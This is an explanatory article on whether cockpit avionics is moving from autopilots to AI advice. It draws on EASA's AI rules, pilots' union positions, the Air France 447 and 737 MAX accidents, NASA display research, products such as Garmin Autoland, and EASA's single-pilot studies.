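The 2023 consultation on Issue 02 drew 900 comments from 34 organisations, according to EASA slides. Industry accounted for 49%, research for 21%, authorities for 15% and airlines for 4%. The breakdown has no separate category for pilots, but their associations have since criticised EASA's plans publicly.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. In January 2026, the ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, published a joint position paper, which de Vos (2026) describes in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* as uncompromising on human control.

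The ECA's demand is compatible with Level 1 but conflicts with Level 2B, where the machine has partial authority. It is also stricter than current practice with conventional automation, since some Airbus autopilots fly resolution advisories by themselves. The association has a stronger case against giving such authority to a learned system with a broader task than collision avoidance. It bases its warning on the present state of the technology.

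In the same article, EASA points to the limits on criticality and learning in service, and says that explanations and human-centred design should help people understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. These measures reduce the risk, but EASA has not given up on shared authority. Such systems may be a long way from approval. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, although EASA gives no dates in its own comments to Halldale.

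The ECA also considers AI unsuitable for safety-critical use if it is a "black box", meaning that people cannot follow its reasoning, and wants AI to meet the same standards as other equipment. EASA agrees that AI must not be riskier than an equivalent conventional system. But it accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a model fully, and wants them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. For example, a conventional program could reject any suggested airport whose runway is too short for the aircraft. Such a check would limit the harm from unexplained mistakes, but only those that someone had anticipated.

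Another dispute concerns pilots' data. The ECA wants manufacturers and airlines to use it only with pilots' collective consent, and never for punishment or commercial gain. Issue 02 could increase the amount of such data, because EASA wants recordings of how a system and its user interacted before an accident, possibly including voice communications and images of the user's actions. EASA notes that official accident investigations do not aim to assign blame, but it also wants airlines to monitor how crews use the system and manufacturers to monitor how it performs in service. The ECA's demands would therefore have to cover everyday recordings as well as those from accidents.

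## Whether avionics is moving from autopilots to advice

If avionics is moving from autopilots to advice, more new equipment should inform pilots or suggest options and leave the flying to them. The case for this change comes largely from accidents in which automation failed and the crew could not tell why.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report of July 2012 that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most, but by then the aircraft had stalled.

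The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit at 35,000 feet. When the measured speeds began to disagree, the computers disconnected the autopilot and then the autothrust. They also switched to a control mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up far too hard for that altitude. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

The computers had detected the disagreement, but the cockpit's message screen listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, without giving the cause. The screen also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made the pilots fear they were flying too fast. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other pilot said "we've lost the speeds". Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which includes turning off the flight directors.

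A disconnected autopilot stays off until a pilot presses a button, but the flight director's command bars disappeared when the computers rejected the airspeed readings and came back by themselves when the readings seemed to agree again. The table shows the first 95 seconds.

| Seconds after autopilot disconnection | Command bars | Vertical target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Visible | Hold cruising altitude |
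| 3 to 12 | Gone | |
| 12 to 16 | Visible | Return to cruising altitude |
| 16 to 21 | Gone | |
| 21 to 31 | Visible | Climb at 6,000 ft per minute |
| 31 to 37 | Gone | |
| 37 to 38 | Visible | Climb at 1,400 ft per minute |
| 38 to 42 | Gone | |
| 42 to 95 | Visible | Climb at 1,400 ft per minute |

The pilot's inputs already had the aircraft climbing at about the target rate of 6,000 feet per minute, so the bars were now commanding a climb that the pilot had caused by mistake. The continuous stall warning began after 46 seconds and lasted 54 seconds. For most of that time the bars called for a climb, although a pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

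The BEA considers it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars. It also thinks their disappearance and return made them more credible, because a pilot could assume that the equipment would show them only when they were valid. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then discarded the data it relied on. Lowering the nose could therefore start the warning again.

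Displays were only part of the problem. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. Crews in earlier incidents had also doubted the stall warning and had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed.

The accident is a good argument for a clear status display, because no message explained the failure to the crew and a command display was wrong. But it can also be an argument for more automation. In a BEA simulation without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled to the left but its pitch and altitude changed little. An autopilot that could hold a safe pitch and thrust without airspeed data might therefore have prevented the accident.

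### The 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and no cockpit message showed that it was active.

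Unlike the A330's computers, which compared their sensors and stopped flying the aircraft, MCAS kept acting without making any comparison. Boeing's remedy improved both the automation and the information given to the crew. The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. Boeing also fixed a warning of such disagreement, which had not worked on most of the aircraft.

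### NASA's display for unreliable airspeed

Adding sensors does not always help, because identical sensors can fail in the same way at the same time. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, give the example of an XL Airways A320 that crashed off the French coast in 2008. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen, and the computers used their readings over those of the one that worked. The aircraft stalled while the crew was testing its stall protection.

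The NASA team designed a diagram that shows which sensors supply each display and automatic system. Valid data is green, usable data of lower quality is white, and invalid data is amber. If the airspeed sensors fail, for example, the diagram shows white lines from the backup sources and marks the autopilot in amber as unavailable. Later versions also list the pitch and engine power that suit the aircraft's weight and the conditions, so the pilots can fly safely without an airspeed reading.

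Because the diagram contains much of what a checklist would explain in words, the team shortened the checklists. The one for unreliable airspeed went from six pages to three. Across three series of simulator experiments, 34 crews from four US airlines tried versions of the design. The second series compared it with the standard checklists:

| Failure | Standard checklist | Diagram and short checklist |
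|---|---|---|
| Blocked airspeed and altitude sensors | 12 min 25 s | 9 min 21 s |
| Left hydraulic system | 12 min 54 s | 8 min 57 s |

The savings were 25% and about 30%. Pilots liked the design, but their usability ratings for the airspeed diagram fell in the second series, when they had learned about it only in a classroom, and recovered in the third, after they had practiced in the simulator.

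Completion times varied widely, and the 14 ratings of the airspeed diagram in the second series suggest that only about seven crews used it. The crews got the diagram and the short checklist together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Etherington and colleagues conclude that workload fell, but the ratings they report cover only the new design.

On Air France 447, the stall warning began after 46 seconds, so saving three minutes on a checklist would not have helped. Crews in the simulator also saw the message "UNRELIABLE AIRSPEED", a diagnosis the Air France crew lacked. That message and the pitch and power settings might have helped more, but both depend on the computers recognising the failure. If several sensors agree on the same wrong value, the diagram could show false data in green.

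Today's emergency checklists do not require pilots to look at system diagrams. If a short checklist omits information because the diagram shows it, the diagram becomes essential equipment and may cost more to certify. This is one reason a display that pilots like may take years to reach airliners.

### Systems that inform

Runway overrun alerting is already in service. Airbus's version predicts where the aircraft will stop and compares this with the end of the runway. For an aircraft that touches down at 140 knots (72 metres per second) and slows at a steady rate, the stopping distance is

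distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which a dry runway might allow, the aircraft needs about 1,300 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second squared, on a wet runway, it needs about 1,730 metres. If 1,500 metres remain, the landing is safe only on a dry runway.

Airbus's system handles this case with the message "IF WET: RWY TOO SHORT", which shows uncertainty without a percentage. The computer may not have good data on the runway surface, but the crew can look outside or ask the controller. If the runway is too short even when dry, the system warns the crew to abandon the landing. Within a minute, it can go from informing the crew to calling for maximum braking and reverse thrust after touchdown, and if the automatic brakes are on, it can apply full braking itself.

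Surface alerting warns of other aircraft on the runway. Honeywell demonstrated such a system, SURF-A, on a test aircraft in 2025 and was aiming for certification in 2026. It uses broadcast positions, so it cannot warn of a vehicle or aircraft that is not broadcasting.

Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, a survey for FLYING magazine, found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits, some of which were already selling them. The survey covers three products for general aviation:

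- PlaneDNA digitises and analyses maintenance records. It may help an owner or mechanic, but it does not help a pilot decide anything in flight.
- PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean, looks for hazards in camera images to help prevent collisions. Its developers have sought certification from the FAA and EASA.
- Merlin Pilot, from the Boston company Merlin, offers help to a pilot and is meant to fly autonomously later.

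PilotEye leaves the avoiding manoeuvre to the pilot, unlike TCAS II, which chooses one. The cockpit transcription tool that Daleo describes also only informs.

### Systems that suggest

Garmin introduced Smart Glide in 2021 to help pilots of light aircraft after an engine failure. When the pilot activates it, the system suggests an airport that the aircraft can probably reach without power and sets a course for it. With a compatible Garmin autopilot, it also steers there at the best gliding speed, but the pilot still has to land the aircraft.

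Small errors in the wind can decide whether the suggestion is right. In this invented example, an aircraft is 6,000 feet above the ground and glides 9 feet forward for every foot it descends, at 80 knots. In still air it can glide 54,000 feet, or 8.9 nautical miles. A headwind reduces this range in proportion to the ground speed:

| Headwind | Ground speed | Glide range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 kt | 8.9 nautical miles |
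| 10 kt | 70 kt | 7.8 nautical miles |
| 20 kt | 60 kt | 6.7 nautical miles |

An airport 7 nautical miles away is within gliding range with a 10-knot headwind but not with a 20-knot one. A display that gives only one range does not show how close this decision is, and a pilot who glides past a good field to reach the airport may end up unable to reach either.

Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI comes closest to the decision support that the diversion experiments tested. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). It is named after the decision procedure that Lufthansa and others teach. In September 2026, EASA presented it in Cologne as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for aviation AI systems.

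Kairós says that the crew can trace the software's reasoning and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Reaching the final does not certify the software, and Ryan reports no tests of whether crews decide better with it. The experiments with diversion and icing aids give reasons to test the software with wrong or missing data before relying on the pilot to catch its mistakes.

SyberJet, a maker of light jets, unveiled its SyberVision cockpit in October 2026. *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the cockpit has six touchscreens and will include an AI assistant called SyberPilot. A SyberJet test pilot said the automation would anticipate the pilot's needs and suit people without extensive training on the avionics. The announcement does not explain which decisions SyberPilot will help with or whether it will show its confidence.

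SyberVision also includes an autopilot, an autothrottle and computer-controlled flight controls, so its designers are adding an assistant and more automatic control at the same time.

### Systems that act

Garmin Autoland can land an aircraft whose pilot is no longer able to fly. A passenger presses a button, or the system starts by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then does the following:

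1. It chooses an airport, taking into account the weather, terrain, fuel and runway length.
2. It flies there and broadcasts its intentions to controllers and other aircraft.
3. It lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

Autoland chooses an airport in a similar way to a diversion assistant, but it acts on its first choice instead of offering it to the pilot. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot. The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020 for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Other light aircraft have since received it.

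Autoland completed its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and landed near Denver. According to the aircraft's operator, Autoland started by itself after the pressure loss, and the two pilots, who were conscious and had put on oxygen masks, chose to leave it on. Autoland still broadcast an automatic radio message that the pilot was incapacitated.

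The pilots used Autoland to reduce their workload in an emergency, although it is mainly meant for aircraft with nobody able to fly them. The false radio message did no harm here, but it is another case of a machine misreading the pilot. One landing is also too few to estimate the system's reliability, since a system that failed half the time could easily succeed once. The evidence for its reliability comes mainly from testing before certification.

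Merlin aims for autonomy in normal flight as well. Siff describes Merlin's product as a virtual safety pilot, and autonomous flight as a future capability. A human safety pilot watches the person flying and takes over if necessary. Merlin has flown its system on test aircraft with pilots on board. If the company's plan works, customers could first buy the system to help a pilot and later let it do the flying.

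The table compares the cockpit systems. "None reported" means no such display appears in the product announcements or press reports, though the designers may still include one.

| System | Role | Status | Uncertainty shown to the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus overrun alerts | Informs and commands, can brake | Certified | A condition: "if wet" |
| Honeywell SURF-A | Informs | Tested in 2025, certification planned for 2026 | None reported |
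| PilotEye | Informs | Certification sought | None reported |
| ForeFlight transcription | Informs | Announced | None reported |
| Garmin Smart Glide | Suggests, can steer | Certified | None reported |
| FOR-DEC AI | Compares options | Demonstrated | Yes, form not described |
| SyberPilot | Assists, details not announced | Announced | None reported |
| Garmin Autoland | Acts | Certified | None reported |
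| Merlin Pilot | Assists, later meant to act | In test | None reported |

### Proposals for fewer pilots in the cruise

Large airliners need at least two pilots. EASA studied two ways of reducing this number, citing progress with uncrewed aircraft and industry needs. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rests, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

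A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) carried out the research, which included simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluates those experiments. In June 2025 EASA published the conclusion that the research could not sufficiently show that one pilot is as safe as two in current cockpits. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA could not recommend the change without more research and new technology.

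According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the study found that today's cockpits could not adequately make up for several risks of leaving one pilot alone. That pilot might fall ill, become tired or drowsy, or make a mistake that a colleague would have noticed. These risks applied even when the pilot was alone only during the cruise.

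"Rules out" in that headline is too strong, because the study's conclusion applies to current cockpits and does not show that one pilot could never be as safe as two. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia reported in January 2025 in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

Equivalent safety is a demanding standard. In an invented example, each pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. If the two pilots' illnesses are unrelated, both become incapacitated in the same hour once in a trillion hours. An aircraft with one pilot and an automatic landing system that fails once in 100 uses would lose both means of landing once in 100 million hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

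The real difference would be smaller, because contaminated food or a loss of cabin pressure can affect both pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, the resting pilot could also return to the cockpit, but this may help little in a sudden emergency. On Air France 447, the captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and he had not seen how the problem began.

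### Whether advice makes it easier to remove a pilot

Pilots' unions accept automation that helps two pilots but not automation that replaces one of them. IFALPA argues in a working paper for ICAO that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot compensate for a missing pilot. The US Air Line Pilots Association also opposed the European plans, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025). FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association welcomed EASA's conclusion as clear but said the idea has stalled only for now.

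One worry is that assistants will gradually take over the second pilot's work until airlines can argue that they no longer need one. The DARWIN assistant is some evidence for this, since it is meant for flights with one pilot at the controls. EASA also concluded that reduced crews would depend on new cockpit technology, so every assistant that works well could weaken the case for two pilots. AFM.aero expects Airbus to continue its research despite the pause.

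Manufacturers can reply that the same equipment may make two-pilot crews safer. NASA's airspeed diagram helped crews of two, and withholding it because someone might later use it with one pilot would deny those crews that help now. SyberJet's cockpit is for light jets with a single pilot, so its assistant would not replace anyone.

Kairós's promise that the pilot remains the decision-maker does not settle the dispute, because one pilot working alone could still make every decision. To protect the second pilot's job, the unions need rules on crew size as well as on who decides.

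Advice alone also cannot fully replace a second pilot, because an assistant that only informs or suggests is useless if the sole pilot is unconscious. An airline that wanted to fly with one pilot would need a system that can detect this and land the aircraft, such as the automatic landing function that DARWIN tested. Advice combined with autonomy therefore threatens the second pilot's job more directly than advice alone does.

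Human-factors research gives another reason to keep two pilots for now. In NASA's tests of airspeed failures, the autopilot and autothrottle stopped working, so one pilot flew by hand while the other worked through the checklist. A single pilot would have had to do both jobs, which took two pilots more than nine minutes on average in the second series, even with the new display.

This does not mean that pilots should use as little automation as possible. Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* reports that pilot Alex Fiorini told a business aviation safety meeting in October 2026 that pilots need to recognise when automation stops helping them. This is good advice for pilots who can see what the automation is doing, but the crews of Air France 447 and the two 737 MAXs that crashed had too little information to do so.

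### Direction and pace

Decision support is growing, but it is not replacing automatic control. Airbus's overrun system can warn the crew and then brake, and Smart Glide can suggest an airport and then steer towards it. Manufacturers combine advice and control in one product because both use much of the same data. Once a computer has worked out which airport is within gliding range, an autopilot can follow the route to it with little extra computation.

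Whether avionics is moving from autopilots to advice depends partly on the aircraft. In a light aircraft with one pilot, nobody else may be able to land if the pilot falls ill, so even an imperfect automatic landing is better than none. An airliner has a second pilot, and an automatic system has to be at least as good as that pilot to justify replacing them. This helps explain why the FAA certified Autoland in 2020, while EASA is still asking for evidence that airliners could manage with one pilot in the cruise.

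Simple alerts and suggestions are already in service, but AI assistants with a broader role are further away. Ryan reports that SyberJet plans to start flight tests of SyberVision in 2027 and to deliver the first aircraft with it in 2032. Ryan also reports that the comment period on EASA's first proposed AI rules closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. Such dates often slip, as with EASA's three-year delay on reduced crews.

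Uncertainty displays have made the least progress. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that a confidence display could reduce stalls. Yet only two of the nine systems in the table are reported to show uncertainty in any form. One uses the words "if wet", and the other is a demonstration. Manufacturers are adding more advice to cockpits, but they have announced little that would help pilots judge when to reject it.
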